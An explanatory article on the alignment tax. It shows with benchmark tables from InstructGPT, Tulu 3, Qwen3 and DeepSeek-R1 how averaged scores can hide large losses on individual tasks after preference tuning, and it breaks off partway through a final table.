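# How Averaged Benchmark Results Hide Uneven Losses from Preference Tuning

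## What is an alignment tax, and how do benchmarks measure it?

An alignment tax is the performance that an AI model loses on some capability because its developers trained it to behave as people want. Researchers mostly use the term for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests can unintentionally weaken other skills, such as translation. Developers usually measure the loss by comparing the model's scores on the same tests before and after this training. Some writers also count added expense and delay as part of the tax, but these tests measure only lost performance.

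### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, which its developers train only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

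Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns by predicting the next token, but from prompts paired with good example answers. These teach it the question-and-answer format. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write such examples and fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts.

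Preference tuning, which usually comes next, uses judgements of which answer is better. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. They used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that estimates, as a single number, how much people would like a given answer to a prompt. The SFT model then wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and the team adjusted the SFT model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting from the original SFT model limited the changes. The team made these adjustments with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the resulting models are also called PPO. A variant called PPO-ptx also keeps training on ordinary pretraining text, which the team added to limit losses on public benchmarks.

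Many later developers do without the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the model directly on pairs of answers so that it favours the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than it did before.

Recent models often also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking the answer, for instance to a mathematics problem, and not from human preferences. Comparing a finished assistant with its base model measures the combined effect of every training stage. To isolate the losses from preference tuning, evaluators have to compare the model just before that stage with the model just after it.

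### Benchmarks, metrics and suites

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule, called a metric, for scoring the answers. The simplest metric is accuracy, the percentage of items the model gets right.

F1 gives partial credit for short written answers. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced. The score combines them:

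F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "April 15, 1912" and the model writes "1912", precision is 1, recall is 1/3, and F1 is 0.5.

BLEU, a metric for translation, measures what share of the one- to four-word sequences in a model's translation also occur in a human translation, and it penalizes output that is too short. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, mainly measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the model's summary. Researchers generally report all of these metrics in points on a scale from 0 to 100. F1, BLEU and ROUGE measure similarity to a reference text, so a correct answer can lose points for being worded differently.

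Testers also choose how to prompt the model and how to score its answers. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only the question or instruction. In few-shot testing, it begins with worked examples, commonly between three and eight according to Lambert, and the model can copy their format. For multiple-choice questions, testers can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, or let it write an answer and check for an exact match. Lambert reports that testers more often use probabilities for base models and exact match for fine-tuned models, and that scores can drop sharply when the required format differs from the way the model writes. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same prompt and scoring rule both times, because testers could otherwise mistake a change in format for a change in capability.

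A benchmark suite is a set of benchmarks whose results are reported together. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses a suite of five that is typical of current research: MMLU for general knowledge, IFEval for following instructions, ARC-Challenge for reasoning, HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics.

### The per-task change

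Take a suite of K tasks and number them from 1 to K. The per-task change on task i is

d_i = score after training − score before training

in points of that task's metric. A negative d_i is a loss. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, uses the same quantity with the same sign, on three tasks of 160 items each. At that size a change of 5 points means 8 items.

The task average of the changes is their ordinary mean, with each task counting equally:

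d̄ = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_K) / K

The average change in benchmark scores equals the average score after training minus the average score before.

An invented example with four tasks shows how much room the average leaves.

| Task (metric) | Before | After | d_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (accuracy) | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Summarization (ROUGE) | 30 | 32 | +2 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 35 | 36 | +1 |
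| Reading comprehension (F1) | 68 | 56 | −12 |
| Task average | 50.75 | 49.75 | −1 |

In the table, three tasks improved after training and reading comprehension fell by 12 points, so the average score fell by one point. A developer who reported only that average would be accurate, but the average would be the same if all four tasks had lost one point each. That would be a very different outcome for anyone who needs the model to read documents.

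What separates the two cases is the spread of the d_i. One measure of it is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a change from the average change:

s = √( [ (d_1 − d̄)² + … + (d_K − d̄)² ] / K )

The standard deviation, s, is about 6.5 points for the table and would be zero if all four losses were equal. It does not show which task changed or in which direction, so it helps to report the largest single loss alongside it. A concentrated loss, such as the one on reading comprehension here, is a loss on one or a few tasks that is much larger than the average change.

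The average can also hide a concentrated loss when no other task improves. If one task in a suite of twenty drops 20 points and the other nineteen don't change, d̄ is again −1.

Gains are common, though, because training after the base model is built also teaches models to do well on tests. Lambert cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between the first version and the second, which had new fine-tuning on a largely unchanged base. Gains of that size can offset a large loss when scores are averaged.

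### One capability or a whole suite

An alignment tax originally meant more than a drop in test scores. The topic entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as the additional cost of making an AI aligned. Its readings include a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky on added development time and a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano. *Alignment Tax*, a similar entry on the related site LessWrong, counts developer time, extra computing and decreased performance as part of the tax.

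In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured the performance part of the tax, under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". They tested the effect of a prompt rather than preference tuning. The prompt contained fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was always polite and helpful, and they compared benchmark scores with and without it. On two Python programming benchmarks, the smaller models did markedly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. At the largest sizes, the same prompt therefore brought a bonus in programming and a tax in word prediction. The two results do not come from identical models, however, because the programming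 models had received extra training on code.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to preference tuning, using it for losses on "certain tasks that we may care about". Jan Leike, one of the two leads of that team, later listed three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. These are performance taxes, development taxes (researcher time, computing, pay for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes. He worries that any of them may discourage developers from aligning their models. *Code Red!* (2025), a paper on language models for programming, adopts the same three categories.

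Leike defines the performance tax for one capability at a time. If the unaligned model has performance Z on capability X, and the more aligned model has a lower performance Z′ on X, there is a performance tax on X. The tax is negative when alignment training raises the score. By this definition, the invented model has a tax of 12 points on reading comprehension and a negative tax on each of the other three tasks, but no overall tax.

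Leike also proposes measuring the tax as the extra computing the aligned model needs when answering to get back to Z. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. In another example, it needs four answers on a tenth of all tasks, and Leike puts the tax at 40%, though counting only the extra answers, as in the first example, would give 30%. Either figure expresses the tax as a single percentage, even though nine tasks in ten need no extra computing.

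Other researchers define the tax over the whole suite from the start. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; D_eval) − Φ(θ_safe; D_eval)

where θ_pre and θ_safe are the model's parameters before and after safety training, D_eval is a general evaluation suite and Φ is the score on it. The subtraction runs the other way from d_i, so here a loss is positive. Kim and colleagues fill in what Φ leaves open. They scale each benchmark score to lie between 0 and 1, take the mean over the K benchmarks, and subtract the mean after training from the mean before. Apart from the scale, their measure is exactly −d̄. The invented model pays a tax of one point by this definition, and so does a model that loses one point on every task.

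A single number is useful for ranking methods, as when Kim and colleagues compare a dozen ways of selecting training data. But a method may score well overall by improving on most benchmarks at the expense of one, and readers could not see that loss from the number alone.

The difference also occurs in real models. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on safety data with SFT and then DPO. Its IFEval score fell 12.4 points, from 64.33 to 51.94, while its MMLU score fell only 1.4, from 73.50 to 72.14. The mean loss over the six tests they count as general capability works out to 5.1 points, which is far from either of those losses. They report all the individual scores and caution against drawing conclusions from the summary figure alone.

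The starting model is a second complication. In the formula, θ_pre is a pretrained model, but the experiments use an "Instruct" model that has already had instruction and preference training. Kim and colleagues also start from such models. Both studies therefore measure the performance lost in a further round of training, which may differ from the loss in turning a base model into an assistant.

Sometimes a paper reports the average and mentions the unevenness only in passing. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests a method that aligns models by changing the pretraining data, not by preference tuning, reports a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average benchmark performance, "with notable variance across benchmarks". A reader who wants to know what such a model can no longer do needs the individual d_i. How uneven are they in real models, after allowing for sampling noise? If they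 are uneven, which ways of averaging and which choices of benchmark hide the largest losses?

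## What did InstructGPT lose, task by task?

The first detailed public table of such losses appeared in 2022, in an appendix to the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. It gives benchmark scores for four versions of GPT-3: the base model, the SFT model, PPO and PPO-ptx. They tested each version at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) and ran most of the language tasks both zero-shot and few-shot. Although the models are long out of date, the table is still useful because a reader can follow a single task through each kind of training.

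### The tasks

Eight of the tests measure ordinary language skills and have separate zero-shot and few-shot scores.

| Task | What the model has to do | Items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Pick the most sensible continuation of a short paragraph | 10,042 | Accuracy |
| WSC | Work out which noun a pronoun refers to | 104 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Decide whether a statement follows from a passage | 277 | Accuracy |
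| SST | Label a snippet of text as positive or negative | 872 | Accuracy |
| QuAC | Answer a run of linked questions about a paragraph | 7,306 | F1 |
| SQuADv2 | Answer from a passage, or reply that the answer isn't there | 11,873 | F1 |
| DROP | Answer questions that require reasoning over facts in a passage | 9,536 | F1 |
| WMT 2015 | Translate sentences from French into English | 1,500 | BLEU |

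The benchmarks differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred, so one question is worth almost a full point on WSC and less than a hundredth of a point on SQuADv2.

In a typical DROP item, the passage lists the share of a city's population in each of five age bands, and the question asks which group had the second most people. The correct answer is "25 to 44". The zero-shot prompt contains one instruction, the passage and the question. The few-shot prompt adds four other passages with their questions and answers. Few-shot prompts for SQuADv2 also add four passages, those for QuAC add two, and those for the other tasks add fifteen worked examples. The zero-shot DROP prompt has no example answers, but zero-shot prompts for SQuADv2 and QuAC can include earlier questions about the same passage with their answers, which may show the model what a short answer looks like.

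The table also covers bias, toxicity and truthfulness, which are closer to what the training was meant to improve. It includes two summarization datasets as well, one of 2,354 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and one of 2,500 Reddit posts. All twelve ROUGE scores for one dataset match those for the other to three decimal places. That is unlikely to happen by chance, so one row is probably a copying error, but nothing in the paper indicates which. The printed score rises from 19.6 for the largest GPT-3 to 22.0 for PPO-ptx, which may be a real gain on one dataset but can't safely be counted as a gain on both.

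### What PPO-ptx optimizes

PPO and PPO-ptx share one training objective and differ in a single coefficient. In slightly simplified notation, training tries to maximize

objective(φ) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_φ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E_pretrain[ log π_φ(x) ]

Here φ stands for the parameters of the model being trained, and E for an average. In the first average, x is a customer's prompt and y is the model's answer. In the second, x is a piece of text from GPT-3's training data.

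The term r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer, and the term with β is the penalty for drifting from the supervised model. The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of π_φ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x), where π_φ(y | x) is the probability that the tuned model gives to its answer and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the supervised model gives to the same answer. The average of this log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so researchers call the term a KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If the tuned model is ten times as likely as the supervised model to give some answer, the log ratio is about 2.3 and the penalty is about 0.046 points of reward.

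The term with γ, the pretraining term, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. γ is 0 for PPO, which removes the term, and 27.8 for PPO-ptx. The other safeguard, the KL penalty, applies only to answers to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining term covers the much wider range of text that GPT-3 learned from.

The extra term doubled the training time, because the team used eight pretraining examples for each of the 256,000 training episodes (one prompt and one answer each). With four examples per episode, the model's predictions of pretraining text often got worse during training. With 32, the results looked better to human raters in preliminary tests, but training took several times as long.

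### Zero-shot scores at 175 billion parameters

The last two columns give the per-task change from GPT-3, calculated before rounding.

| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx | Change, PPO | Change, PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 | −3.8 | +2.6 |
| WSC | 74.0 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 73.1 | −5.7 | −0.9 |
| RTE | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 | +14.1 | +10.5 |
| SST | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 90.0 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
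| QuAC | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 | −8.0 | −1.0 |
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 | −20.6 | −4.5 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 | −14.5 | −12.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | −14.8 | −4.6 |

PPO lost points on six of the eight tasks. It lost between 14 and 21 points on three of them, but gained 14 on RTE. On SQuADv2 and translation, the 175-billion-parameter PPO model scored below the untuned 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, which reached 52.0 and 30.7. This means preference tuning lowered the scores on those two tests by more than a hundredfold increase in size had raised them.

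PPO-ptx recovered much of what PPO had lost, but unevenly. It recovered 16.2 of the 20.6 points lost on SQuADv2 and 10.1 of the 14.8 lost on translation, but only 2.2 of the 14.5 lost on DROP. The remaining DROP loss of 12.3 points is 45% of GPT-3's score on that task, while the model's other seven changes range from −4.6 to +10.5 points.

The smaller models followed a different pattern. These are the zero-shot changes from the GPT-3 of the same size, for the three tasks with the largest losses and for SST:

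| Task | PPO, 1.3B | PPO, 6B | PPO, 175B | PPO-ptx, 1.3B | PPO-ptx, 6B | PPO-ptx, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −6.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −4.5 |
| DROP | −3.0 | −7.6 | −14.5 | −3.0 | −9.3 | −12.3 |
| French to English | −10.8 | −9.8 | −14.8 | −4.9 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| SST | +22.5 | +20.4 | +2.2 | +22.0 | +28.5 | +0.2 |

PPO's losses on the first three tasks were largest in the largest model. The pretraining term improved translation at every size, but at the two smaller sizes it did not improve zero-shot results on SQuADv2 or DROP. At 6 billion parameters, PPO-ptx did slightly worse than PPO on both.

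The huge gains on SST can mislead. Without examples, the two smaller GPT-3 models got about 60% right on a two-choice question, not far above guessing. With fifteen examples in the prompt, the 6B model got 93% right before any tuning, and PPO-ptx scored 0.7 points lower. Most of the apparent 28.5-point gain therefore arose because the base model could already recognize sentiment but did badly without examples. Someone comparing only zero-shot averages would credit tuning with the whole gain.

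### With worked examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompts change the picture for the losses too. At 175 billion parameters:

| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx | Change, PPO | Change, PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | −3.2 | +2.9 |
| WSC | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 | −14.4 | −1.0 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 | +9.7 | +15.1 |
| SST | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
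| QuAC | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 | −9.4 | +1.6 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | −17.8 | +0.2 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | −7.5 | −1.9 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | −13.4 | −3.2 |

With PPO-ptx, most of the losses shrink or disappear. SQuADv2 goes from −4.5 to +0.2, QuAC from −1.0 to +1.6, and DROP from −12.3 to −1.9. There are two tiny exceptions. WSC stays one question below GPT-3 in both formats, and SST falls from just above GPT-3 to just below. Translation improves least among the tasks with sizeable losses, and its 3.2-point loss is now the largest.

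On DROP, four worked examples raised GPT-3's score by 7.7 points and PPO-ptx's by 18.1, which more than doubled PPO-ptx's score with no further training. PPO-ptx had evidently kept most of the ability that DROP is meant to measure, but did not show it without examples. This is still a loss for users who give no examples, but the zero-shot score alone is not enough to distinguish it from a loss that persists however the user asks.

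Even with examples in the prompt, PPO trailed GPT-3 by 17.8 points on SQuADv2 and 13.4 on translation, and its loss on WSC grew from 6 questions to 15. The prompt format therefore explains much of PPO-ptx's apparent loss but little of PPO's loss on these tasks.

### Which stage caused the losses?

Subtracting neighbouring columns in the table tentatively splits each loss between SFT and the reinforcement learning that followed. Of the 14.5 points that PPO lost on zero-shot DROP, the SFT model had already lost 11.7. It had lost 6.6 of the 20.6 points on SQuADv2 and 2.0 of the 14.8 on translation. On QuAC, the SFT model scored 2.7 points higher than GPT-3, and PPO ended 8.0 points lower. By this estimate, supervised training caused most or all of the loss on DROP, HellaSwag and WSC, and reinforcement learning caused most or all of it on SQuADv2, translation and QuAC.

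The DROP result depends on the prompt. With few-shot prompts, the SFT model scores 0.6 points above GPT-3, and the whole loss comes from training after SFT.

A more serious problem is that PPO did not start from the SFT model in the table. Ouyang and colleagues trained the models they call SFT for 16 epochs, or passes through the example answers. They started PPO from separate models, which the table omits, trained for only two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in. They had tried one and two epochs, with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining data. The 10% mix stood out in human ratings of the finished PPO models, although the team thought the exact choice mattered little.

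Another experiment in the paper suggests how much this matters. The team tracked the DROP and SQuADv2 scores of a 1.3B PPO-ptx model during training, and early on it beat GPT-3 on both. The 1.3B SFT model in the table is worse than GPT-3 on both, zero-shot and few-shot, and trails it by 12 points on few-shot SQuADv2. So at that size, the model that went into reinforcement learning had not suffered the losses in the SFT column. Whether the same holds at 175 billion parameters is unknown, but the DROP figure of 11.7 out of 14.5 is best read as the effect of a long run of supervised training on one model, not as a loss that the PPO model started with.

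Two comparisons are safer. Comparing GPT-3 with PPO shows the combined effect of supervised training and reinforcement learning. Comparing PPO with PPO-ptx nearly isolates the effect of the pretraining term, since both started from the same kind of checkpoint and used the same reward model, but the team also tuned learning rates and picked the final models by human ratings.

### Attempts to tune the losses away

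The value of 27.8 for γ came from a sweep, a series of training runs that differ in one setting. On the 1.3B model, values of 20 or more brought DROP and SQuADv2 back to the level of GPT-3. Higher values also lowered the reward on held-out prompts, which is the reward model's measure of the quality that training was supposed to produce, but human ratings hardly changed. Tasks differed in how strongly they responded to γ, and the team settled on one value that seemed to work well at all three model sizes.

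That recovery appears in the few-shot scores but not in the zero-shot ones. With γ at 27.8, the 1.3B model scored 58.3 on few-shot SQuADv2, compared with 58.9 for GPT-3, and 23.9 on few-shot DROP, compared with 25.4. In the zero-shot format, it scored 6.5 and 3.0 points below GPT-3, no better than with γ at 0. The published sweep used to choose γ tracked only SQuADv2 and DROP, so it left out translation, where PPO-ptx trails GPT-3 at every size and in both formats.

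A simpler remedy would be to keep γ at 0 and raise the KL penalty, β, so that the model cannot drift as far. The team also tried this on the 1.3B model, using the original GPT-3 as the reference instead of the supervised model, which should help preserve GPT-3's skills. They raised β in steps to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, but scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Evidently, penalizing drift on customers' prompts could not replace continued training on general text. The KL penalty was still useful alongside the pretraining term, since human raters liked the models best when β was around 0.01 to 0.02, and values of 0 and 2 both gave poor results.

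The size of the losses also depended partly on how long training ran, even with the pretraining term. The team trained the 1.3B model with PPO-ptx for 512,000 episodes, twice the normal number, using three random seeds. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and gradually fell to slightly below them. All three of these experiments used the smallest model, so they are weak evidence about the 175B model, where the largest remaining loss occurred.

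### "Minimal performance regressions"

The paper's abstract reports that InstructGPT models (here, the PPO-ptx models) are more truthful and less toxic "while having minimal performance regressions on public NLP [natural language processing] datasets". That is a fair description of the 175B model's few-shot results, where the largest loss was 3.2 points. It does not fit the zero-shot results, where the same model scored almost 50% lower than GPT-3 on DROP.

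The body of the paper is more exact than the abstract and says that PPO-ptx still lags behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation, and that these losses need more work. Oddly, this statement accompanies a chart of few-shot results, where the 175B model had caught up on SQuADv2. It describes the zero-shot results better. The discussion section claims that the team mitigated "most of the performance degradations" and calls the results good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique. The paper says a few pages later, among its open questions, that mixing in pretraining data does not completely remove the losses.

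The introduction to the original paper named four datasets on which RLHF had caused losses: SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and the French-to-English set. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues published at NeurIPS, the introduction mentions only "certain public NLP datasets", though the results section still names the three tasks where PPO-ptx lagged.

OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), went further, stating that "we don't have to compromise on GPT‑3's capabilities", as measured by academic tests. Further down, it lists the alignment tax as a limitation and claims only that the pretraining mix reduces the losses. A customer who relied on the opening paragraphs would not have guessed that any task had lost 12 points. The customer also could not have looked up the product's exact scores, because OpenAI deployed updated versions of the models,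 trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method.

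## How unevenly do later models lose and gain?

Most later models score higher on average after preference tuning. Their largest losses are smaller than InstructGPT's, but their scores change about as unevenly. In reports from 2024 and 2025, the same training often raised one score by about 20 points and lowered another by 3 to 6.

### Early reports

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that preference tuning lowered the benchmark scores of their small models and raised those of their large ones. But among InstructGPT's PPO models, the largest had lost the most on SQuADv2, DROP and translation, so size alone doesn't predict how much a model loses.

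A year later, *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) included a table in which the average score barely changes. Liu and colleagues used human ratings of answers to train GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, in two ways. The SFT version learned only from answers that people had rated highly. The Chain of Hindsight version, which used the paper's new method, saw a worse and a better answer to the same prompt, with labels such as "Bad" and "Good", and learned to write text that fits the label. Both versions also kept training on pretraining text, as PPO-ptx does. The researchers then ran both versions on 22 standard tests.

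The SFT version averaged 40.54 zero-shot, compared with 40.60 for GPT-J. Liu and colleagues describe this as a decrease after alignment and suggest that it reflects an alignment tax. But some individual scores changed by much more than 0.06 points. Twelve fell, seven rose and three stayed the same. The score rose 3.0 points on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and fell 1.5 points on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Without BoolQ, the average loss would have been 0.20 points, more than three times as large.

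The tax also disappears when the prompt includes examples. With one example, the average was 42.53 both before and after SFT, and with several it rose from 39.38 to 39.59. Chain of Hindsight raised the zero-shot average to 40.95, described in the paper as a "moderate" improvement, but half of the 22 scores fell. Most of the improvement came from a 6.3-point gain on WSC, the small pronoun test.

These changes are small, and Liu and colleagues tested only the tuned models. They took GPT-J's scores from its original paper, so a slight difference in test setup could create or hide a change of a few tenths of a point.

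### The preference stage on its own

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports scores immediately before and after preference tuning for three assistants that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Each went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table shows the change from the SFT model to the DPO model, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
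|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | +21.1 | +23.3 | +19.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | +10.5 | +8.6 | −3.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +9.3 | +12.2 | not listed |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +8.3 | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +8.1 | +2.4 | +0.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +2.8 | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | +1.2 | −3.1 | not listed |
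| PopQA (often obscure facts) | 0.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| BigBenchHard (varied reasoning) | −1.0 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (code) | −2.3 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| HumanEval+ (code, stricter checks) | −2.8 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| Safety (mean of six tests) | −5.9 | −5.4 | −2.2 |
| Task average | +4.1 | +3.6 | +2.2 |

AlpacaEval has by far the largest gains. In this test, a judge model compares each answer with another model's answer to the same prompt and picks the better one. Preference tuning trains a model to win very similar comparisons. Without AlpacaEval, the average gains shrink to 2.6, 1.8 and 0.3 points, so nearly all of the average improvement at 405 billion parameters came from this one test.

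Safety fell at every size. The 8B model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 while its average rose by 4.1 points. The captions to the result tables describe each training stage as "improving core skills", which fits the averages but not the safety scores, even though *Tulu 3* lists safety among those skills. Some people would not call this an alignment tax, since safe behaviour is an aim of alignment rather than a capability lost to it, but the average still hides a concentrated loss.

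The skills that got worse also differed across the three model sizes. DPO lowered both code scores in the 8B model and raised both in the 405B model. On MATH, it raised the score by 10.5 points in the 8B model and lowered it by 3.5 in the 405B model. A developer who tests a training recipe on a small model can't assume that the same scores will fall in the full-size model.

Later training can hide a loss. The 405B model's MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 with DPO, then rose to 67.3 with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Comparing only the SFT and final models would show a gain of 3.9 points. The 8B model's safety score instead fell further, to 85.5. The tables start with the SFT models, so they don't show any losses from Llama 3.1's supervised training.

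Tülu 3 is also evidence about DPO in particular. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) applied several algorithms to one 7-billion-parameter model. It found that DPO was among the strongest on factual accuracy, while the model trained with PPO best combined brevity with offering constructive alternatives when it refused a request.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the same institute, makes a broader claim of "gains at each stage" for a later family, the Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The paper compares the SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages test by test, so readers can check how far that claim holds for each skill.

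In their headline results, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think beats its predecessor, OLMo 2 Instruct, on 15 of 16 tests, often by a wide margin. On MATH, it scores 96.2, compared with 49.2. The exception is PopQA, where the score drops from 37.2 to 30.9. The two models have different base models and pretraining data, so this drop doesn't prove there is an alignment tax. Still, a user who upgraded for the better average would get a model that answers fewer questions about obscure facts correctly.

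### From specialist to general assistant

Developers now often train a model to reason first, with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming, and then train it to be pleasant and useful in general. The later stages may reduce some of the specialist skill. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) documents this for Qwen3-32B.

Qwen3-32B can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode). Two more stages followed the reinforcement learning on reasoning. "Thinking mode fusion" is supervised fine-tuning on examples with and without written-out reasoning, which taught the model to switch between modes. "General RL" is reinforcement learning on a wide range of everyday tasks. The table therefore reflects more than preference tuning. All the scores are for thinking mode, and an asterisk marks the team's own unpublished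 tests.

| Test | After reasoning RL | After mode fusion | After general RL | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolUse* | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | +22.2 |
| CounterFactQA* (spotting false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | +17.7 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | +12.0 |
| Multi-IF (instructions over several turns) | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 | +11.6 |
| LengthCtrl* (writing to a set length) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | +10.9 |
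| Arena-Hard (chat) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | +7.0 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 68.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 | +6.3 |
| BFCL v3 (calling software functions) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 | +1.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | −0.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | −0.5 |
| AIME'24 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | −2.7 |

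The twelve scores rose by a mean of 6.9 points. Scores fell on the four tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming and rose on the other eight. Mode fusion accounts for 1.9 of the 2.4 points lost on AIME, and general RL accounts for slightly more than half of the loss on LiveCodeBench.

Three of the twelve tests are the team's own, and they supply 61% of the total net gain. The mean for the nine public tests is +3.6. Outsiders can't check whether questions in the team's private tests resemble the training material.

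Unlike most reports, this one names the losses. The team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized ability on hard problems, and it chose to "accept this performance trade-off to enhance the model's overall versatility". That seems reasonable for a general assistant. The losses are also small. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the 2.4-point loss there amounts to less than one problem, and the team gives no margins of error for these scores.

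The size and direction of the change also depend on the mode. In non-thinking mode, general RL raised the AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and GPQA-Diamond from 50.4 to 54.6. In thinking mode, where the user lets the model reason at length, the same stage lowered both scores by about half a point.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports much larger swings. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from its V3 base model, using only rewards for correct and properly formatted answers. R1-Zero was strong at mathematics but hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the company returned to the V3 base model and trained it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, which produced an intermediate model, Dev1. Further reinforcement learning and supervised training produced Dev3, and a final round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

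The first column of changes below compares Dev1 with R1-Zero, and the second compares R1 with Dev3. The means cover 20 of the 21 published results, leaving out a programming-contest rating that isn't on a 100-point scale.

| Test | R1-Zero to Dev1 | Dev3 to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | +25.4 | +25.5 |
| IFEval | +25.1 | +5.2 |
| ArenaHard | +23.4 | +16.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | −12.5 | +5.2 |
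| Chinese SimpleQA | −7.6 | −3.2 |
| AIME 2024 | −18.9 | +1.7 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | −30.1 | +1.5 |
| Mean of 20 tests | −0.2 | +4.2 |

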